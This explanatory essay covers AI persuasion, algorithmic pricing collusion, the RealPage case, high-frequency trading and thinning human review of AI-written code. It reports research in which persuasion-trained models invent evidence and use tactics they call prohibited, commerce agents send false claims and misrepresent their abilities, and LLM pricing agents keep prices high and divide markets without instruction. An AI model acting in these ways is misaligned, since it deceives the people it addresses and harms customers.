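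A later experiment supports this reading. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to prosecute historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor had no opponent and a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to identify. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far it shifted the juror's estimate.

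Before training, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters could raise a sceptical juror's probability of conviction from 10% to about 59%. After training, it could raise that probability to about 96%. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones.

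Competition could still explain why such training spreads. Suppose two sellers use untrained Llama and share the market equally. If one trains its model, El and Zou's figures suggest that it would win about 56% of the customers. The other could get back to half by training too. Neither would then have gained anything, and customers would read slightly more misleading pitches from both. El and Zou did not test what happens when both sellers train their models. They also did not measure what a seller might lose through refunds, lawsuits or a damaged reputation, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much a seller would lose overall by not training.

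Studies in which models actually compete with each other give mixed results. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The 13 models had no special training for the task, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. Many of these may have been mistakes, since logged reasoning was available in 218 cases and confirmed a bad intention in only 33 of them.

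The odds that a model would send such an email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same business, so one dishonest competitor might make others less honest. Falling revenue made no detectable difference. Li and colleagues compared the models' profits with and without rivals, but not their honesty, so they cannot say whether competition caused the false claims.

It is also unclear how often deception wins. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), models bid against each other for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions. They learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result, according to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). But models given explicit permission to deceive did so more often without winning more. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), models competed as investors in internet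 memes, some of them harmful, and the more ethical models finished higher overall.

### Keeping the gain without the harm

El and Zou suggested checking for harmful behaviour during training and suppressing it. Wei and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with their prosecutors:

- They gave the model a list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics. This helped a little at first, but the model soon returned to the unacceptable ones. Its written reasoning sometimes identified a tactic as prohibited just before it used it.
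- They trained the model on examples of honest persuasion before rewarding it for results. This helped more, but the effect also faded.
- They trained the model to recognise invented evidence. It became almost perfect at this and went on using about as many misaligned tactics as before.
- They changed the reward, subtracting a penalty for each misaligned tactic. This cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but the model gained much less persuasive power.

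The best results came from combining the list and the penalty with honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Misaligned tactics fell by 72.1% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 60.5% in an 8-billion-parameter model, while persuasiveness rose by 31.0% and 48.5% respectively. A developer can therefore reduce these tactics and still keep some, but not all, of the gain in persuasiveness. The penalties worked better against coercion than against distortion, which includes the invented evidence. The same model served as juror and inspector, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to avoid what that inspector noticed.

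These remedies depend on a developer that wants to use them. A seller that gives up some persuasiveness to be honest may lose customers to one that does not, unless someone else changes the incentives. Model suppliers can do some of this. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API, the system rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks. Deceptive sales practices are already illegal in the United States, but a seller is penalised only if someone discovers the deception and proves it.

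The operator of a marketplace can also make honesty profitable. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested a simulated market in which sellers had reputations and could also offer warrants, a kind of guarantee for their claims. With warrants, deception fell almost to zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or financial distress, and their profits were higher than with reputation alone. But in a price war, deception rose to about the level found in markets without warrants.

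## Pricing software that keeps prices high

El and Zou rewarded their models for winning an audience's approval, a proxy for sales. A firm can reward pricing software directly for profit, so the software may deliver what its operator wants while customers pay more. Two rival firms can end up with high prices this way even if neither asked for cooperation and their programs never communicate.

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns 1,000 cents an hour. If one cuts its margin to 9 cents, every driver goes there, and it sells 200 litres and earns 1,800 cents an hour. Once the other station matches the cut, the drivers split evenly again and each station earns 900 cents an hour, 100 less than at the start.

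If the other station takes a day to match a price cut, the station that cut first gains 19,200 cents, then loses that gain over the next eight days because its margin is lower. If the other station has software that monitors its rival's price and matches the cut in five minutes, the gain is about 67 cents and is gone 40 minutes later. A station that expects such a quick response has little reason to cut its price.

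Quick responses also make it cheaper to raise prices. Suppose both stations have margins of 9 cents and one goes back up to 10. It earns nothing until the other follows, and this costs it 900 cents an hour. If the other follows within five minutes, the first loses 75 cents and recovers them in 45 minutes at the higher margin. If the other takes a day, the first needs nine days to recover its losses. The second station could keep all the drivers by staying at 9 cents, but only for the few minutes before the first came back down.

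Tacit collusion occurs when firms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the two stations cooperate by not undercutting each other, and drivers pay more as a result. At most, the stations reach the cooperative optimum, where prices maximise their joint profit.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

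Antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that the policy has been lenient towards tacit collusion partly because people find it hard to achieve. They tested whether simple programs would find it easier.

The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that dates from 1989. Each program kept a table with a row for every combination of prices the two firms could have charged in the last period, and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 entries. An entry is an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updated the entry it had just used:

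new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest entry in the next row)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ, which is below 1, sets how much future profit counts. The programs first chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest entry. They had no information about the market at the start, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

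Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is what firms earn under ordinary competition and 100% is the most they could earn together by cooperating. Over 1,000 sessions with two firms, the average was 85%.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program might have failed to undercut its rival. So the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price too in response. After a short price war, both returned to the old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

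The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment work. When δ was 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to later losses, the average fell to 16%, and up to about 12 points of that could come from the limited menu of prices. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, also earned close to competitive profits. The high prices therefore depended on punishment, which the programs had learned by trial and error.

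### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no record of which stations used the software or when they adopted it, so they searched each station's pricing for abrupt changes typical of automation. Most of the changes they found occurred around 2017.

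A station might also have bought the software because its margins were already changing. To reduce this problem, the researchers based their estimates on adoption by headquarters, which is less likely to depend on conditions at a single station.

Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated a 28% increase in two-station markets where both adopted, and found no change where only one did. The 28% figure is often quoted, but it comes from the draft. The abstract of the published article extends the pattern to three-station markets and gives no percentage.

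Better forecasting may explain part of the increase in margins, but probably not all of it. Software that predicts demand well can find times when drivers will pay more, and a station can profit from this without any collusion. But stations with no competitor could use better forecasts too, and their margins did not rise. Forecasting also does not easily explain why markets with one adopter looked no different from markets with none. It could still contribute to the increase if, for instance, good forecasts help each station anticipate what the other will charge.

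The study could not show how the software raised margins. The software may have learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano's programs did, or its makers may have given it a simple rule to match the price at the station across the road. The arithmetic of the two stations also holds for a fixed rule. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, wrote cautiously in a summary of the work that the software may have softened competition.

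### Language models as price-setters

Q-learning programs need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them, whereas language models are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models in almost the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (January 2024, revised August 2026).

In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 each set prices for one firm over 300 periods. Each copy received its cost, both firms' prices and its own results from the last 100 periods, and its notes to itself from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or price wars, or that the competitor was also a computer program.

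The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One added that the model should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other added a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but substantially higher under the first, where they sometimes exceeded the cooperative optimum and the firms' joint profit came close to the maximum. A manager could easily write either sentence without expecting it to affect how hard the firm competes.

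The models wrote down their plans, so Fish and colleagues could look for a reason for the high prices. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The model set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. Concern about price wars therefore affected prices, but it appeared rarely in the plans and is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

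The pricing data also fit a pattern of punishment and reward. When one model lowered its price, the other tended to lower its own for several periods, and when one raised its price, the other tended to raise its own too.

The 2026 version of the paper reports that the results hold for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning, as well as for the older GPT-4. They also held under random noise in the market, unequal demand and competition between different kinds of pricing agent. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on controlling such behaviour, describes a 2024 study in which language models ran firms that sold several goods and chose how much of each to supply. The models divided the markets between them without communicating. The paper also cites 2026 work by Affonso in which an online platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that complemented each other and exploited the biases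 of AI shopping assistants.

Fish and colleagues say that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This finding is weaker evidence of collusion than the German study, because better forecasting could also raise a firm's markup, whether or not its rivals use the same technology.

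### Whether programs learn fast enough

Calvano and colleagues discussed a weakness in their 2020 simulations. At a typical setting, their programs needed 850,000 periods to settle. With a new price every five minutes, that would take about eight years, and no real market would stay unchanged for that long.

They replied that profits began to rise long before the programs had settled, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. To test the second idea, they paired trained programs with new opponents. The average score fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned worked only against its old opponent. The score then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. For a petrol station, a tenth of eight years is still a long time, but in financial markets, where prices change far more often, millions of interactions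 can take place within days or hours.

The objection is weaker against the experiments with language models. At five minutes per period, their 300 periods would take 25 hours, and prices were already high in the last 50 periods. It remains uncertain whether the models would also keep prices high outside a simulation, where costs change and a competitor may cut its price for reasons unrelated to cheating. Calvano and colleagues warned that programs may have difficulty distinguishing such a cut from a deliberate attempt to win customers.

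### RealPage and the pooling of rivals' data

The largest legal dispute over pricing software involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Dozens of tenants sued after the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of it in 2022. The federal government sued RealPage in 2024 and added six of the country's largest landlords as defendants in January 2025.

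According to the Justice Department, competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information, which its software used to set rents. The software also had features that limited rent decreases and aligned prices between competitors. RealPage hosted meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information.

In the experiments of Calvano and Fish, each firm has its own program, the programs use only prices that any customer could see, and coordination emerges as they respond to each other. RealPage allegedly collected private data from competitors and let each benefit from the others' data. Such a system works from the first day, without having to learn to punish firms that cut prices. It also leaves contracts, data feeds and minutes of meetings that investigators can find, whereas Calvano's programs left no trace of concerted action.

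How much the software raised rents is less clear. Prosecutors said that one landlord began increasing rents within a week of adopting it and raised them by more than 25% within 11 months, but one landlord's experience cannot show what its rents would have been without the software. A lawyer for RealPage, the other party to the dispute, told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies".

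In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle with the federal government. The main terms require it to:

- stop using competitors' confidential data when the software calculates a rent;
- train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old;
- avoid models that estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases or aligned prices between competitors;
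- stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and stop discussing trends based on confidential data at its meetings;
- accept a monitor appointed by the court and cooperate in the case against the landlords.

A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing or pay a financial penalty, according to Real Estate News (2025, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*). Renters got money through separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, which ended that case but not necessarily the wider litigation, according to Strupp (2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The District of Columbia is still suing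 RealPage and several landlords, although a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360 (*RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the federal settlement a sham. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing", he told Common Dreams. The two petrol stations support part of his objection, since they can stop competing using only each other's posted prices. But this may not be "price fixing" in law, because neither station has agreed to anything.

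### What the new state laws cover

State legislators responded faster than Congress. They introduced seven bills on algorithmic price fixing in 2024 and 33 by July 2025, most of them about rent, according to Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing*. Colorado's governor vetoed one, but four states had passed laws by the summer of 2026.

California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, restricts the use and distribution of "common pricing algorithms" in every industry. New York's law applies only to landlords. It was the first statewide ban on their use of rent-setting algorithms and followed similar bans in cities including Seattle, Philadelphia and Minneapolis, as JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* explains. Connecticut's law is also limited to housing. A corporation that breaks it faces a penalty of up to $1 million, according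 to Baker McKenzie (2026).

New Jersey's governor signed the fourth law in July 2026, and it takes effect a year later. National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections* explains that the law centres on a "coordinating function". Software performs this function if it collects sensitive information from two or more landlords and uses it to recommend rents, lease terms or occupancy levels. The definition also covers software that gives several landlords recommendations from the same or a substantially similar algorithm in a way that helps them set prices in parallel. Landlords may still use ordinary spreadsheets that need human analysis.

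These laws mainly address the pooling of data. It would be hard to say that two petrol stations in California share a common algorithm if each runs its own program and reads the other's signs. New Jersey's wording comes closer to covering learned coordination, since two landlords who consult the same language model might be using a substantially similar algorithm. But it applies only to housing, and no court has interpreted it yet.

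Regulators could instead examine what a program does. Calvano and colleagues suggested that agencies and courts demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which can't be done with a human manager. Testing language models is harder, because Fish and colleagues found that changing one harmless-looking sentence in the instructions can alter the prices. An agency would have to test the model together with its exact instructions. A firm could run the same test before deployment, and would then have trouble claiming that it didn't expect the high prices. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

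### Too little rivalry

High prices spread when firms stop competing, whereas flattering chatbots and misleading sales pitches may spread because firms compete for the same customers. In Calvano's simulations, the average score, on which 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when one firm entered and left the market at random. More competitors therefore help customers here, but they worsen over-automation, in which firms replace more workers than is good for the firms as a group.

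This also weakens the excuse that competition left an operator no choice. A landlord who declined RealPage's software could keep setting rents as before, and if neighbouring landlords charged more, they would probably find tenants more easily. The landlord gave up a share of the extra profit. One operator's decision to decline could also help customers. In the small German markets, a single station that did without the software seems to have been enough to protect drivers at every station in the market.

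## The speed race in stock trading

Trading firms on stock exchanges, like petrol stations with pricing software, profit from responding quickly, but speed does not help the trading firms keep prices high together. They compete for a prize that doesn't grow when they get faster, so one firm's gain from being quicker is another's loss. A trading firm that gives up on speed protects nobody, unlike a petrol station that does without the software, because a faster firm takes the profit it would have made.

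High-frequency trading means using programs to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Much of it takes little cleverness because the opportunities are often so obvious that the fastest program wins.

### How a price goes stale

Most stock exchanges run a continuous limit order book, an electronic list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Traders can add or cancel an offer at any moment. When a new order matches an offer on the list, the trade happens at the listed price. If several offers have the same price, the oldest is filled first. The exchange processes orders and cancellations for each stock one at a time, in the order they arrive.

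Suppose a market maker, a firm that makes money by standing ready to buy and sell, offers to buy shares in a fund at £10.00 and to sell 1,000 of them at £10.02. The gap between the two prices is the spread. News from Chicago then makes the shares worth £10.06. The market maker tries to cancel its offer to sell, while five other firms send orders to buy at £10.02. If all six saw the news at the same moment and have equally fast equipment, each has a one-in-six chance of being first. Five times out of six, the market maker sells its shares for £40 less than they are worth.

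Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, after latency, the delay between a signal and the response to it. In this example it costs the market maker about £33 on average each time such news arrives. If the market maker trades 10,000 shares with ordinary investors in between, it has to widen its spread to break even, charging them about a third of a penny more per share.

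Traders have long made money by knowing something others don't, but here all six firms know the same thing at the same time and one still makes a profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute this profit to the design of the exchange. The order book processes messages one at a time, so one firm has to be first, however small its lead.

### Why every firm buys speed

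Firms have spent heavily to be first. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a privately built cable from 2010 that cost $300 million. It ran between Chicago and New York in a nearly straight line and cut the round trip for data from about 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. Microwave links were soon faster.

Suppose six equally fast firms share a prize of £60 million a year, so each wins £10 million. A faster link costs £5 million a year. If one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and makes £55 million after paying for the link, while the other five make nothing. If all six buy it, they are equally fast again, and each makes £5 million instead of £10 million. A firm that then cancelled its link would save £5 million but lose its £10 million share of the prize. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms face it again whenever someone sells a faster link.

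Budish and colleagues found this pattern in the real market for two investments that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund that trades on exchanges around New York. Their prices move together over a minute or an hour, but over a few milliseconds one can move before the other. A fast trader can then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

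The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011, because firms had become much faster at taking it. The typical profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout, even though competition normally shrinks the profit from an obvious trade. This profit depends on how far prices jump when news arrives, which faster equipment does not reduce. How often opportunities arose depended mostly on market volatility. Budish and colleagues estimate that this one trade was worth roughly $75 million a year.

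### Measuring the races

We can learn little about the total from one pair of investments. Ordinary market data are not enough either, because they record trades and successful cancellations but not the failed attempts of firms that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used a record that includes those attempts. Britain's financial regulator, where O'Neill worked, required the London Stock Exchange to hand over every message between it and its traders about the 350 largest British companies. The record covers 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015 and contains about 2.2 billion messages.

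The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel offers for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together, usually within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), that the second could not have been a reaction to the first.

Researchers found an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute, for each company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British firms. If messages arrived at random, one or two pairs a day would arrive as close together as those in a race. The most common winning margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order.

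Races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of them, based on the price a second later.

The total depends on what counts as a race. There are more races if two messages can be up to 3 milliseconds apart, and fewer if they must be within 50 microseconds of each other. The table gives the main estimates and the range across the definitions that Aquilina and colleagues tried.

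| Measure | Main estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trading volume that took place in races | 21% | 10–44% |
| Race profits per £1 billion traded | £41,900 | £20,000–£74,000 |
| Fall in the cost of trading if races ended | 17% | 7–42% |
| Race profits in the world's stock markets, per year | $5 billion | $2.3–8.4 billion |

The last row is the least certain, because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange to the whole world. It also leaves out similar races in currencies, government bonds and other markets. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy and volatile, the estimate rises to $7 billion.

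The $5 billion is the size of the prize, not the amount that firms spend on winning it. Firms keep part of it as profit, which is a transfer from other traders. They spend the rest on cables, radio masts and engineers, but the public gains almost nothing from having a price corrected a few microseconds sooner. Competition should push this spending up towards the value of the prize, but the study did not measure how close it has come.

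### Who wins and who pays

Six firms together accounted for more than 80% of wins and more than 80% of losses in the races, as one would expect if several firms are almost equally fast and chance decides between them. An American trading executive told one of the researchers that seven firms were in the "lead lap" in the United States.

Slower participants pay much of the cost. In the London races, firms outside the top six supplied 58% by value of the offers that others traded on, but did only about 20% of the taking. They tried to cancel a stale offer in under 8% of cases, compared with about 35% for the top six, perhaps because they usually learned the news only after someone had taken the offer. But the fast firms also lost money when others sniped them, nearly as much per pound traded.

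Aquilina and colleagues find some truth both in the journalist Michael Lewis's 2014 claim that the market was "rigged" and in the view of the head of a lobby group for high-frequency traders, who called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 42 pence towards the races, which is too little to affect how one should save for retirement, but the cost is substantial for a fund that trades billions. Few of the people who pay have reason to complain, because each transaction costs them so little, while a handful of firms have billions of dollars a year to defend.

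### Have fast traders made trading cheaper?

According to Romero, defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and trading partners easier to find. They have a good case for automation in general. Trading became clearly cheaper when computers replaced people on trading floors, and automated systems let market makers update thousands of prices as conditions change.

The timing of the fall in trading costs weakens the argument for speed. Aquilina and colleagues, citing earlier research, point out that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, but the race continued long after that. Around 2011 firms measured their advantage in milliseconds, and ten years later in microseconds or even nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Computers may well have narrowed spreads, even though the later gains in speed did not.

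In the London data, firms that supplied offers to trade earned about 0.23 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) on average outside races, but lost 1.83 in them. They have to recover those losses from everyone else. Averaged over the trading outside races, race profits came to about 0.53 basis points. The average spread cost investors just over 3 basis points, so race profits equalled about 17% of it, the figure in the table.

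That calculation assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving and that ending the races would not otherwise change how people trade. Budish also helped to devise the remedy that the estimate supports. Even so, the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, because market makers that lose money to snipers must recover it somewhere. Two of the six fastest firms supplied a good deal of liquidity, taking about £2 of offers in races for every £3 they supplied. The other four took £5 for every £1 they supplied, so it is hard to believe that their speed in races made trading cheaper.

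### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute all trades in that batch at the single price at which supply equals demand. The programs could keep trading as before, but the exchange would treat orders within a batch as simultaneous.

In the earlier example, the market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.02 after the news has made them worth £10.06. Firm A's order to buy arrives 5 microseconds before firm B's. On a continuous book, A gets all the shares at £10.02. In a batch auction, A's head start gives it no advantage, and each firm can win the shares only by offering more than the other. Both know what the shares are worth, so they bid the price up to nearly £10.06, and the market maker loses almost nothing. The market maker will usually have had time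 to cancel the offer anyway.

A's 5-microsecond lead would still matter if the interval ended between the two orders. With a tenth of a second between auctions, that would happen about once in 20,000 times, so a firm would be unlikely to pay millions for the lead. Market makers would still lose money to traders with private information, which no auction schedule can prevent. Investors would also wait up to a tenth of a second for a trade.

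Trading firms can prefer the speed race to batch auctions, even though the race wastes their money and the auctions would help investors. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. In the example of the six firms, a ban on new links would raise each firm's profit from £5 million to £10 million. But batch auctions would eliminate the income from sniping as well as the spending on speed.

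### Exchanges that sell speed

An exchange could adopt batch auctions to attract investors who are tired of paying for the race. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) report in *Will the Market Fix the Market?* that all 13 US stock exchanges used the continuous book in early 2019.

The published version of that work, *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024), offers an explanation. Exchanges compete hard on trading fees, so they earn little from trades, but they earn good money by selling speed, for instance through fast data feeds and space for a trading firm's computers next to their own. Ending the race would end most of the demand for these products.

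Suppose an exchange earns $100 million a year from selling speed. It switches to batch auctions, gives up that income, and makes $150 million in the first year from investors who come for the lower costs. Rivals then copy the simple design, and competition drives the new fees to almost nothing. Compared with keeping its speed business, the exchange is $50 million better off in the first year and about $100 million worse off in every later year. It is like the petrol station that cuts its price knowing the other will follow. A newcomer has no speed business to lose, but it also has to expect established exchanges to copy it if it succeeds.

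Some exchanges have tried a smaller change, the speed bump, which delays certain messages by a fraction of a second. A delay that applies equally to everyone doesn't stop sniping, because A's order still comes out 5 microseconds ahead of B's. IEX, the exchange that Lewis's book *Flash Boys* made famous, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but can update the prices of some resting orders without delay. This protects those orders from sniping, but it doesn't protect offers on other exchanges, where the same shares also trade.

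Another kind of speed bump delays only the orders that would trade on an existing offer, which gives a market maker time to cancel. This deals with sniping more directly, but it also lets the market maker back out when an ordinary investor's order is already on its way. Cboe, a large exchange company, proposed such a delay for one of its American exchanges in 2019. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, rejected it in 2020.

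Speed bumps have therefore partly protected some orders on some exchanges, but they have not ended the race. In April 2021, almost five years after IEX became a full exchange, the press reported plans for dedicated satellite links between markets in North America, Europe and Asia. Regulators in several countries have investigated high-frequency trading, but Aquilina and colleagues note that they have not reached a broad consensus on what to do about it. If a rule moved all exchanges to batch auctions at once, no exchange would lose its speed business while its rivals kept theirs.

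## Human review of AI-written code

High-frequency trading leaves no time for a person to approve each order, but many software companies still have people check one another's work. A developer who wants to change a program submits the proposed edits as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging it into the main version. The colleague looks for mistakes and learns how the new code works, which helps when somebody has to repair it later.

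AI tools can write code edits in minutes, and developers use them widely. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and later tools can do far more of the work.

### How the check becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a team of reviewers has 500 minutes a day for reading code and needs 20 minutes for each change. It can review 25 changes a day and receives 20. Then the developers start using AI, and their output rises 2.09-fold, to about 42 changes a day. If the reviewers still spend 20 minutes on each, the backlog grows by about 17 changes a day and reaches nearly 14 days of work after four working weeks. If they review every change on the day it arrives, they have 12 minutes for each, 40% less than before. The company could also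 increase reviewing time by 68%, or let some changes through unread.

AI also makes review a larger share of the work. If a change took four hours to write and 20 minutes to review, the review was about 8% of the total. Once AI cuts the writing to 20 minutes, the review is half. A manager who wants to save more time will try to shorten the review next, even though reviewers are no slower than before. The manager can see the time saved immediately, but not the failures that a careful review prevents.

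*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, a vendor that tracked more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%.

### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company with a "2×" mandate. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

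The company reached its target in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
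| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

At first, reviews backed up. Among merged pull requests that drew written comments from a reviewer, the slowest tenth had taken at least 63 hours from first edit to merge, and this rose to at least 114 hours at the peak. The company then caught up mainly by sending fewer changes through this kind of review, relying more on AI reviewers and, late in the period, on automatic approval. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

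A target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but they don't seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. It is less certain how much of the increase in output was due to AI, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold, but some of their other methods give lower estimates.

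### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert undoes an earlier change, often because that change broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests during the study. If lighter review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, that share should have risen, so the decline is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He et al. also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points.

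Reverts are weaker evidence about slower damage. Developers revert a change only after someone has noticed the fault, and a security hole or a tangled design can go unnoticed for a long time. They may also repair a fault with a new edit instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimate that AI use raised bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but the data did not show whether a fix concerned the same code.

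Failures can also increase while the share of changes reverted stays the same. If a company still reverts 1% of its changes but makes three times as many changes, its users may run into three times as many failures. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because a more lenient check would raise it by approving more bad changes.

### From code to finished software

More merged code does not necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (the saved edits that make up a pull request) rose by 180%. The number of projects rose by 50%, and the number of releases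 (packaged versions of a program) rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. With the values that best fit their data on autocomplete, the formula for one stage is:

output = (0.75 × input^−3 + 0.25 × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Input and effort both start at 1. If the amount of code reaching a stage doubles and people's effort stays the same, the stage's output rises by about 43%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only about 59%, and the gain shrinks further at each later stage.

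The researchers call the model highly stylised, and review is only one of the human steps it covers, so the model can't show how much of the gap is due to review. The newer agents increased pull requests by more than the model predicted from their effect on lines of code, probably because they also do some of the later work, so the gap may narrow.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Reviewers may check less carefully even when they have plenty of time. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school explained why in a 2025 model of what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, reports that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats this result as a special case of a more general one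 and shows how it works.

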